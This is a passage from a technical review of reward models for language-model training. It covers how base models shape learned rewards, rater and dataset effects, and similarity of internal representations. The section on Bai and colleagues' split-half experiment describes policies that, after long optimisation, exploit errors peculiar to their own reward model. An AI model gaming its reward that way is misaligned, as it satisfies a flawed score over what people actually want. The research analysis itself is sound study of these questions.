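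These results are weaker evidence than the count of 21 suggests, because the pairings reuse a small number of models from two families and a single prompt. They amount to one difference between families, observed at several sizes. The implicit reward is a reweighted difference in log-probabilities, so it was bound to resemble the log-probabilities reported alongside it. The implicit-reward analysis does add a search of the whole shared vocabulary, whereas the earlier test used words the researchers had chosen in advance.

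The gap could be growing with model size for a mundane reason. The table uses the same Llama model throughout, so the score for "Freedom" can only have risen because larger Gemma models give the word a lower probability. Suppose Llama answers "Freedom" 20 per cent of the time. If Gemma's probability is 0.2 per cent, the score is 0.47. If it is one in a million, the score is 1.22. Users would hardly notice the difference between these two versions of Gemma, since neither would answer "Freedom" more than once in 500 times. If larger models put more of their probability on their most likely answer, the gap will grow even when that answer stays the same.

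### Inherited values or inherited word preferences

Christian and colleagues describe their finding as the inheritance of values, but it can be described more modestly as the inheritance of associations between words and questions. A language model learns from its training text which words people offer when asked for the greatest thing ever, and a reward model built on it retains some of these associations.

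The difference covers two whole categories of words, holds across many phrasings and reverses when the prompt asks for something bad, which supports interpreting it as a difference in values. A preference for the word "freedom" alone would not produce that reversal across a category, but associations between words would. If Llama's training text more often describes freedom as great and loneliness as terrible, Llama's probabilities will show the full pattern even if it has no tendency to favour independence over relationships when the two conflict.

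Some details also fit the modest reading better. The tokens that Llama favours over Gemma include "Friend" and "Har", the likely beginnings of the communion words "Friendship" and "Harmony". The test with authority words also supports this reading, since the researchers taught Gemma ten words and the method recovered ten words. They did not check whether the altered model had become more deferential to authority in other respects.

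Testing reward models on full-length answers to questions where the values conflict could separate the two readings. Suppose someone asks whether to accept a promotion abroad or stay near a sick parent. One answer recommends going and the other recommends staying, but both are equally long, careful and kind. If Llama-based reward models preferred the first kind of answer across many such dilemmas and Gemma-based ones preferred the second, even when the answers avoided the words in the dictionary, then "values" would be the right term.

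Malik and colleagues found that the base model affects scores for full-length answers, though this finding does not concern values. They compared how reward models built on Tulu, Llama and Qwen ranked answers written by those same language models. Each group ranked the answers of its own base model, or of a close relative, slightly higher than the other groups did. This preference was statistically significant and remained when they separated the reward models by training data. Reward models trained on Tulu's preference data also favoured Tulu's answers more than those trained on Skywork's did, so the data mattered as well. The reward models may be responding to a familiar style of writing.

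Tests with one-word answers can show that preference training leaves some of the base model's influence in place on questions the training data hardly cover. The theory of underspecified rewards predicts this, because comparisons of long answers do little to determine how "freedom" should rank against "love". These tests cannot show how large the influence is on ordinary answers.

### Base-model differences in trained policies

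Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, found a similar persistence with a task closer to a real conflict of values. A listener has baked a cake or written a poem and asks what the speaker thought of it. The language model is given the speaker's true opinion, from one to five stars, and picks what the speaker would say from eight phrases, such as "not amazing". It may have to choose between a blunt phrase that is informative and a flattering one that is kind.

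The researchers then fitted a model that psychologists had developed to explain people's choices in the same task. It treats a speaker as weighing three things:

$$U = \omega_{\text{inf}}\,U_{\text{inf}} + \omega_{\text{soc}}\,U_{\text{soc}} + \omega_{\text{pre}}\,U_{\text{pre}}.$$

The first term measures how well the phrase conveys the true opinion, the second how good it makes the listener feel, and the third how well it presents the speaker as someone with a particular balance between honesty and kindness. The number $\phi$ describes that balance, from 0 for pure kindness to 1 for pure information.

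They trained policies with all eight combinations of two base models, two preference datasets and two training methods. The base models were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The datasets were UltraFeedback, which a language model labelled with an emphasis on truthfulness and following instructions, and Anthropic's HH-RLHF. The methods were PPO and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the implicit reward $\lambda \log(\pi/\pi_0)$ instead of training a separate reward model.

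The weights changed most in the first quarter of training. UltraFeedback led to more weight on information and HH-RLHF to more weight on the listener's feelings, as their contents suggest. But the Qwen-based policies put more weight on information than the Llama-based ones with both datasets and both methods. Murthy and colleagues conclude that the preference data shift a course that the base model has already set. Christian and colleagues, who cite the study as concurrent work, say the gaps it found were largest at the start and narrowed without closing.

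This is weaker evidence about reward models than it first appears, because a policy should retain traces of its starting model even when the reward is identical. For any two answers, the ideal policy satisfies

$$\log\frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi(y_2 \mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi_0(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_2 \mid x)} + \frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{\lambda}.$$

If two policies have the same reward and the same $\lambda$, the last term is the same for both, so the full difference between their starting models remains. A gap between Qwen-based and Llama-based policies can therefore persist even when their rewards are identical.

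The comparison between base model and dataset is also uneven, because all the PPO runs used one released reward model, ArmoRM, which was trained on parts of both datasets. Changing the dataset in those runs changed the examples that the policy first learned to imitate, but not the reward. Only the DPO runs test the effect of different preference labels. The shared reward may explain why $\phi$ converged only under PPO, where it ended near 0.7 for all four combinations of base model and dataset. Under DPO, it approached 1 for Qwen and stayed lower for Llama.

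### Two halves of one dataset

The smallest change to preference data is a second sample from the same source. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) split about 140,000 comparisons randomly in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained policies against one reward model and used the other only to score the results. Before comparing the two reward models' scores, they subtracted each model's average score on a common set of answers, because the level of a reward model's scores is arbitrary.

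The two reward models gave the policies similar scores until about 150,000 training samples. After that the scores diverged, and the reward model used for training gave the higher ones. Bai and colleagues repeated the experiment with seven model sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion weights, and concluded that larger reward models are more robust.

The policy's early improvement appeared almost in full in both reward models' scores. If each model had simply added its own independent quirks to a common judgement, the second model's score should have risen by a fixed fraction of the first's from the beginning, as it did when Eisenstein and colleagues chose the best of several answers. Optimisation seems to have improved the qualities that both models had learned from their halves of the data before it exploited the errors peculiar to one half. However, a small proportional gap would be hard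 to see while the scores were still low.

Bai and colleagues call the experiment inconclusive because both reward models may fail in the same way. Shared failures are likely because the two halves of the data came from the same crowdworkers, about 20 of whom supplied some 80 per cent of it, and the reward models in each test came from one family of language models. The policies could write at most 32 tokens per answer in these runs, which left little chance of detecting a shared bias toward long answers. The divergence is also in average scores, so both reward models could still have scored the later policy above the earlier one and differed only in how much.

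### Different instructions, raters and datasets

Changing what raters are asked to judge has a far larger effect. Bai and colleagues collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. A reward model trained mainly on one kind did much worse than chance on the other, even though the base models and the company were the same. When a user asks for help with a bank robbery, the more helpful answer is usually the more harmful one, so the two reward models tend to rank the answers in opposite orders.

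This helps explain why the data source had little effect in Christian and colleagues' runs. Skywork and Unified Feedback contain different comparisons but probably favour much the same general qualities, so swapping them hardly changed what the models were trained to reward. Bai and colleagues also found that reward models trained on a mixture learned both tasks, and that larger models were much less sensitive to the mixture's proportions. A larger model can recognise the kind of request and apply the appropriate standard, so the exact mix matters less.

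The effect of using different raters is harder to establish. Bai and colleagues report that Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers agreed on only about 63 per cent of comparisons. The two groups could have wanted different things, or they could equally have wanted the same thing and judged it unreliably. Two groups whose labels each match a common standard 75.5 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would also agree on 63 per cent of comparisons. On a sample of about 320 comparisons, the largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, although it was trained on the crowdworkers' labels. This points more to noise than to a deep difference in values, because a reward model averages out individual raters' errors but would have kept any preference that the crowdworkers shared.

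A clean test of how raters affect a reward model would have two groups label the same pairs, with one reward model trained on each group's labels from the same base model and seed. Studies of released models cannot isolate this effect. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025), for example, examines whose opinions seven released reward models score highly, using categories such as age, disability, race and religion. These models differ in base model and training method as well as in raters, so a difference between two of them may not come from the raters.

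Comparisons of whole datasets provide better evidence. When Pukdee and colleagues trained output layers on the frozen activations of one Llama model, accuracy depended on which of four preference datasets they used. They averaged over five seeds, so chance in training is unlikely to explain the differences. The features were identical in every case, so the differences came entirely from the output-layer weights learned from each dataset.

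One small comparison of released models does use full-length answers. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) used a Qwen3 model to write ten answers to each of 300 prompts and ranked them with three reward models. UltraRM, which has 13 billion weights, ordered 31 per cent of pairs differently from a Llama-based Skywork model and 40 per cent differently from a Qwen-based one. UltraRM's top answer matched the Llama-based model's on 36 per cent of prompts and the Qwen-based model's on 20 per cent, compared with 10 per cent expected by chance.

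The researchers attribute the disagreement to different training data and annotators, but the base models also differ, and the comparison cannot separate these causes. Together, they seem to have a larger effect than changing the pretraining seed. Under the normal approximation that fitted the T5 results, these rates of disagreement correspond to correlations of about 0.56 and 0.30 between the models' scores for answers to the same prompt, compared with 0.76 on summaries for the largest T5 reward models with different pretraining seeds. The prompts and answers also differ, so the gap is only a rough estimate of how much larger the effect is.

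## Comparisons of internal representations

Reward models built on different base models rank some answers differently, possibly because they represent those answers differently. Researchers have compared the internal representations of reward models far less often than those of other neural networks. Results from other networks give reason to expect similar representations across reward models, but also to doubt that preference training would cause the similarity.

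### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues propose the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks trained on different data, and even on different kinds of data such as images and text, are converging on one statistical model of the world. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only the shadows of real objects on a cave wall. In the hypothesis, images and text are like the shadows, and a network that learns enough from either should recover the same underlying reality.

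Huh and colleagues give three arguments for convergence. First, each extra task rules out some representations, so fewer are available to a network that must do many things well. Second, if a best representation exists, two large networks are more likely to find it than two small ones, which may be unable to express it. Third, deep networks tend toward simple solutions. They expect this bias to grow with size, which would keep a huge network from using its spare capacity on an elaborate representation of its own.

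To test the hypothesis, Huh and colleagues measured nearest-neighbour overlap among 78 image models. Models that performed well on a standard set of image tasks resembled one another closely, while weaker models varied more. They then compared language models with image models, using Wikipedia captions and the matching pictures. Language models that were better at predicting text were more similar to the image models, but the overlap reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. That is far above chance, but they leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

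They also prove convergence in an idealised case. Suppose a network learns to distinguish observations that occur close together from observations drawn at random. Its best representation $f$ satisfies

$$f(a)\cdot f(b) = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + \text{constant},$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that $a$ and $b$ occur together. Apart from the constant, the right-hand side depends only on the world. If every event produces its own unique image and its own unique sentence, an image network and a text network will therefore arrive at the same pattern of similarities.

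### Why preference training adds little pressure

The loss used to train a reward model has no such effect on representation geometry. Let $p$ be the probability that a reward model gives to the recorded label, and let $h^+$ and $h^-$ be its final activations for the preferred and rejected answers. The gradients of the Bradley-Terry loss are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h^+} = -(1-p)\,w, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h^-} = (1-p)\,w.$$

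The gradient from each comparison directly pushes the two answers' final activations apart, but only along the output weights $w$. In next-word prediction, the gradient on the final activations is a weighted sum of the output weights for every token in the vocabulary. With 100,000 tokens and 4,096 activations, that sum can point in practically any direction.

Preference training still changes the other directions indirectly, because it adjusts weights that all inputs share. But nothing in the loss makes two reward models change those directions in the same way.

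The strongest reason to apply the first of the three arguments to reward models is that they perform many tasks at once, judging code, mathematics, safety and tone. But a capable base model already has features for these subjects, so the variety of tasks in preference training favors preserving those features more than creating new ones.

Huh and colleagues say that their argument covers only systems optimised for many tasks, because a special-purpose system may do better with shortcuts. For example, they found that CLIP, an image model trained to match pictures with captions, was more similar to language models than the other image models were, but became less similar after further training on sorting images into categories. Similarity between reward models is therefore more likely to come from pretraining than from their preference data.

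### Similarity by chance

Even unrelated representations can have a high CKA. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that the score rises with the number of activations relative to the number of inputs. For two models whose $d$ activations are independent random noise, the uncorrected formula gives roughly

$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{d}{n+d}$$

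on $n$ texts. With 4,096 activations and 1,000 texts, that is 0.80. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, which lowers the figure, but wide models still have an advantage over narrow ones. Searching all pairs of layers for the best match, as Huh and colleagues did, also favours deep models, because they offer more chances of a high score.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the inputs of one model so that the pairing becomes random. They repeat this many times and find the score $\tau$ that only 5 per cent of the shuffles exceed. The corrected score is

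$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\; 0\right).$$

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of language and image models. The correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA with image models fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between capability and nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks' representations are converging on which inputs are close together, but not on the distances between them.

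*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) disputes part of this conclusion. When the correction accounts for a search over layers, the pair of layers with the highest chance score tends to set the threshold. If the best real match is at a pair with a much lower chance score, the correction subtracts too much. The correction itself could therefore have removed the trend in CKA.

A study of reward models could avoid this dispute by comparing only the final layer and using a debiased form of CKA, which averages zero under random pairing. Gröger and colleagues warn that grouped inputs require restricted shuffles, and several answers to one prompt form a group, so the study would also need to shuffle answers only within each prompt. The baseline would then include similarity due to topic, and any similarity above it would reflect how the models distinguish answers to the same prompt.

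### Are untrained networks more alike than trained ones?

*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) makes a more radical criticism, concluding that much of the similarity between language models comes from their shared architecture and that training makes them less similar. The study compared 14 language models from eight families on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness, and checked the results on two larger models. Average CKA was 0.612 between the trained models but 0.864 between randomly initialised versions of them. Nearest-neighbour overlap was also higher without training, at 0.592 compared with 0.435.

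The CKA comparison is hard to interpret. The paper doesn't state which layers went into the two averages, and the trained models' middle layers alone reach 0.944, above the untrained figure. It also uses the uncorrected CKA formula, which would give 0.79 for pure noise with 3,000 activations for each of 800 problems. This inflation may be greater in untrained networks, whose activations probably vary along more directions.

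Neither problem with CKA explains the higher neighbour overlap, since chance overlap here is below 1 per cent. A likely explanation is that untrained networks measure how many words two problems share. Before training, attention spreads almost evenly over a prompt, so the last token's activations contain something like a sum of random vectors, one for each token. If token $t$ occurs $c_t$ times in one prompt and $c'_t$ times in another, the dot product of the two sums is approximately

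$$h\cdot h' \approx k\sum_t c_t\,c'_t,$$

where $k$ is a constant, because different random vectors are nearly at right angles. Two untrained networks have different random vectors but give almost the same table of similarities. Training then replaces word overlap with learned features, on which models agree less completely. If so, trained models can be less alike overall and still share much more of what they know about meaning.

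This explanation also gives Huh and colleagues their best reply. A picture and its caption share no words, so word overlap cannot make an image model similar to a language model. But comparisons of reward models always use text, where word overlap can produce similarity, so researchers should run both untrained networks and the base models on the same texts.

Usama and Chang also tested whether models share information about correctness. They trained a probe, a simple classifier on a model's activations, to predict whether that model would answer a problem correctly. When applied to another model, the probe was right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 62.9 per cent for always guessing the more common outcome. The small advantage could come from recognising difficult problems, since models often get the same problems wrong. Usama and Chang do not describe how they applied a probe to a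 model with a different number of activations.

Removing the directions that the probe used changed only 1.5 per cent of answers on the five problems that all 14 models had solved, and 5.5 per cent on problems that at least ten models had solved. Usama and Chang take this as evidence that the models encode correctness without using it. But a feature that indicates whether a problem is difficult need not help to solve it, so removing it might change few answers even if the models share other features that do help.

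In a reward model, however, a shared feature along $w$ in the last layer necessarily affects the score. The warning applies to earlier layers, where a probe could find information about quality that the model never uses.

### Shared data, shared tasks and shared starting points

Usama and Chang cite a 2025 study by Zeyu Li and colleagues as evidence that overlap in datasets and tasks makes representations more similar. *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (2026) offers a controlled example. The researchers trained 48 small models, each on one of 16 properties of permutations (reorderings of a list). In some cases, one property of a permutation corresponds to another property of its inverse. When the researchers gave a permutation to a model trained on one such property and its inverse to a model trained on the other, CKA was higher than in the control conditions.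 Equivalent tests gave the same result for all eight relations tested. In a separate experiment, with four properties per model, similarity rose steadily across the conditions in only one of twelve cases.

A single task can also be enough to produce a rich representation. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) trained seven models, each on a different geometric task involving cities, and all but one learned an almost perfect map of the cities' coordinates. This qualifies the argument that convergence requires many tasks, because convergence may depend on how much of the world a network must represent to do its task. A network needs the cities' positions to solve the geometric tasks, but it can represent much less and still fit preference labels, since a linear output layer on a frozen base model can already fit most of them.

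Models that share the last stage of training may still keep their earlier differences. *On the Effect of Pre-training for Transformer in Different Modality* (2022) compared networks with different pretraining, and one with none, after fine-tuning on data from a reinforcement learning task. CKA between their representations remained small. The task was far from reward modelling, but the design is well suited to testing whether networks with different starting points converge when they share a final objective.

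### How far preference training moves a base model

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao et al., 2026) measured how reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B differ internally from the untuned model. Both CKA and CCA showed the largest changes in the middle and final layers. Studies of other kinds of fine-tuning, including *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026), also found that later layers change most.

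Le and colleagues trained reward models on labels from a smaller reward model and added a penalty that kept the final activations close to those of the base model. For models trained on HelpSteer3, the penalty raised accuracy from 75.7 to 77.6 per cent on HelpSteer3 itself and from 54.4 to 61.2 per cent on Anthropic's helpfulness data. A penalty ten or a hundred times as strong worked less well, so some movement away from the base model was useful.

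They then trained a probe on the reward models' frozen activations, using human preference labels. With the penalty, the probe was 4.1 points more accurate on HelpSteer3 and 4.9 points on Anthropic's data. This suggests that the base model already had features relevant to preferences and that training on one dataset can damage them. But the penalty may also have helped by keeping the model from fitting errors in the smaller model's labels. The penalty did not always help, though, since it made a Qwen-based model trained on HelpSteer3 less accurate on Anthropic's data.

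*SparseRM* (2025) provides further evidence that much of the relevant information exists before preference training. It predicts preferences from features of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, before any reward-model training. Of the ten features it found most useful for judging truthfulness, four concerned whether a statement was correct. One responded to remarks that something was wrong or untrue.

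Le and colleagues compared reward models with their base model and not with each other, but a common starting point sets a limit on how different two reward models can be. Because CKA is a cosine, the triangle inequality for angles applies. If two reward models each have a CKA of 0.99 with the same base model, their CKA with each other must be at least

$$\cos(2\arccos 0.99) = 2(0.99)^2 - 1 \approx 0.96.$$

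This holds even if one reward model was trained on human preferences and the other on random labels. For reward models with different base models, the same reasoning gives only a wide range of possible CKA values. If the base models have a CKA of 0.70 with each other and each reward model has a CKA of 0.99 with its own base, the CKA between the reward models could be anywhere from 0.47 to 0.87.

It is not known how close to 1 a typical reward model stays, and results from other kinds of training vary. *PRISM* (2026) compared three language models before and after reinforcement learning and found a CKA above 0.998 at every layer. It averaged activations over all tokens, which could hide changes at the last token. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports a similarity of 0.94 after reinforcement learning, measured with a neighbourhood-based version of CKA, while supervised fine-tuning to the same accuracy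 changed the model more. Reward modelling also uses a supervised loss, so reward models may change more than the models trained with reinforcement learning did.

Small samples can also inflate CKA. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports a last-layer CKA of 0.973 to 0.992 between four robot-control models fine-tuned from one backbone on different data, using 30 images per comparison. With so few inputs, random noise in 4,096 activations would give 0.99, so such values are not evidence of similarity without a shuffled baseline.

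### Skywork and ArmoRM, layer by layer

The closest thing to a direct comparison between the internals of two reward models is a small test by Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, which introduces a software library for studying reward models. Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total, and the output layer reads the final total. Nadaf applies the output weights $w$ after every layer $\ell$ and records the gap between the preferred and rejected answers:

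$$\Delta_\ell = w\cdot\left(h_\ell^+ - h_\ell^-\right).$$

The resulting curve shows how the preference builds up from the first layer to the last. Nadaf compared Skywork's reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B with ArmoRM, which is based on Llama 3 8B. The two models' curves had correlations of 0.85 for helpfulness, 0.81 for safety and 0.84 for correctness. Each correlation comes from a single pair of answers, and Nadaf presents the results as motivation for a larger study, not as a general result.

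These correlations would be weak evidence even with more data, because any two curves that start near zero and end high will correlate. Suppose one model's preference grows in equal steps, reaching half its final value halfway through the network, while the other's grows with the fifth power of depth, reaching half only after 87 per cent of the layers. The two curves still have a correlation of 0.82.

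A larger sample in the same study shows a difference of this kind. Across 200 pairs for each quality, Skywork's preference reached half its final size at about 90 per cent of the network's depth on average. ArmoRM's reached that point at 73 per cent for helpfulness, 78 per cent for safety and 64 per cent for correctness. Part of this difference may come from the method. ArmoRM scores 19 qualities and weights them according to the prompt, but Nadaf used the plain average of its 19 output directions. The final gaps along that average were only 0.02 to 0.10 points, so random fluctuations could easily have crossed the halfway mark early.

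In both models, the last layer's feed-forward block (the part that processes each token separately) was among the ten largest contributors to the preference on at least 192 of 200 pairs. But components with large contributions did not necessarily have large causal effects. Nadaf swapped each component's activations between a preferred and a rejected answer and measured how much the score changed. Across three pairs of answers per model, the correlation between contribution and effect averaged −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM. Two reward models could therefore have similar curves but compute their preferences differently.

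The study's overlap figures compare the components each model uses for different qualities, not the components of one model with those of the other. Skywork uses much the same components across qualities, with an overlap of 0.82 to 1.00, while ArmoRM's overlap is 0.43 to 0.67.

Nadaf also computed directions for six traits from contrasting pairs of texts and measured the cosine between each direction and $w$. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions would typically have a cosine with $w$ of about 0.016 in absolute value.

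| Trait | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 0.074 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | −0.052 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.080 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.047 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.062 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.080 |

Skywork's $w$ points almost equally towards confidence and hedging, which should be opposites. The six directions therefore probably share a component that has little to do with the traits they are named after, which weakens the evidence that the two models reward very different things. Nadaf's causal test does not resolve this, because it mostly reproduced the cosines. Adding each direction to Skywork's activations raised the reward by 2.8 to 2.9 times the direction's cosine with $w$ for all six traits.

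Both base models belong to the Llama 3 family, so even a firm finding of similarity could reflect what they shared before preference training. Applying each reward model's $w$ to the layers of its untuned base model would show how much of the curve was present before that training.

### The missing comparison

No study appears to have compared the representation geometry of reward models from several families and checked the result against their base models. It is therefore unknown whether preference training makes reward models' internal representations more similar, less similar or neither.

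Work on sparse autoencoders has not filled this gap. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, and researchers interpret each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. *SAFER* (2025) uses one to find safety-related features in a reward model. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds one into the reward model so that researchers can trace each score to a few features. Each dictionary describes one model's activations, so comparing reward models would require matching features between dictionaries, for example by checking whether they respond to the same texts.

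It is less clear whether anyone has tried to transfer a learned reward direction from one family to another. Usama and Chang cite work from 2025 that used linear maps to transfer behaviour between language models, so the idea is feasible. Researchers could run ordinary, unlabelled texts through two base models and fit a linear map $M$ that predicts model A's final activations $\phi_A$ from model B's activations $\phi_B$. They would then train an output layer on each frozen base model, using the same preference data, and compare two scores for new answers:

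$$w_A\cdot M\phi_B \quad\text{and}\quad w_B\cdot\phi_B.$$

The map is fitted to activations rather than scores, so it cannot simply learn to reproduce a ranking, as a stitch fitted freely at the last layer can. If $M$ predicts A's activations well on new texts and the two scores rank answers similarly, preference training has selected corresponding directions in the two models. If $M$ predicts well but the rankings differ, the base models share a geometry, but the preference data have not determined a common direction within it.
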